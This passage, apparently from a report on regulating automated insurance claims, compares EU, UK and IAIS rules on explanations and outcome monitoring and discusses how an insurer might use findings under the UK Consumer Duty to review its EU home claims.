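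| EIOPA's opinion | Yes | Depends on the risk | Expected, but the opinion is not binding |
| FCA rules and Consumer Duty | Yes | Not for each decision | Yes |
| UK law on automated decisions | Yes, if the decision has a significant effect | On request, if no person was meaningfully involved | No explicit duty |
| IAIS paper | Only through national supervisors | On request | Recommended |

Of these rules, only the Consumer Duty clearly obliges an insurer to look for harm across home claims. An EU country's own conduct rules may do the same, so an insurer has to check the law in each market. One weakness of the Consumer Duty is that "good outcomes" is a broad standard and the insurer does most of the measuring. Article 22 is narrower, but it lets a claimant demand something specific, and a court can decide whether the insurer provided it.

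A group that uses the same system in Britain and the EU can also apply what it learns under the British duty to its EU claims. If its London team finds that asking for a second photograph hardly ever changes a payment, the group has good reason to check its EU claims for the same request, even though Article 22 would never have prompted that check.
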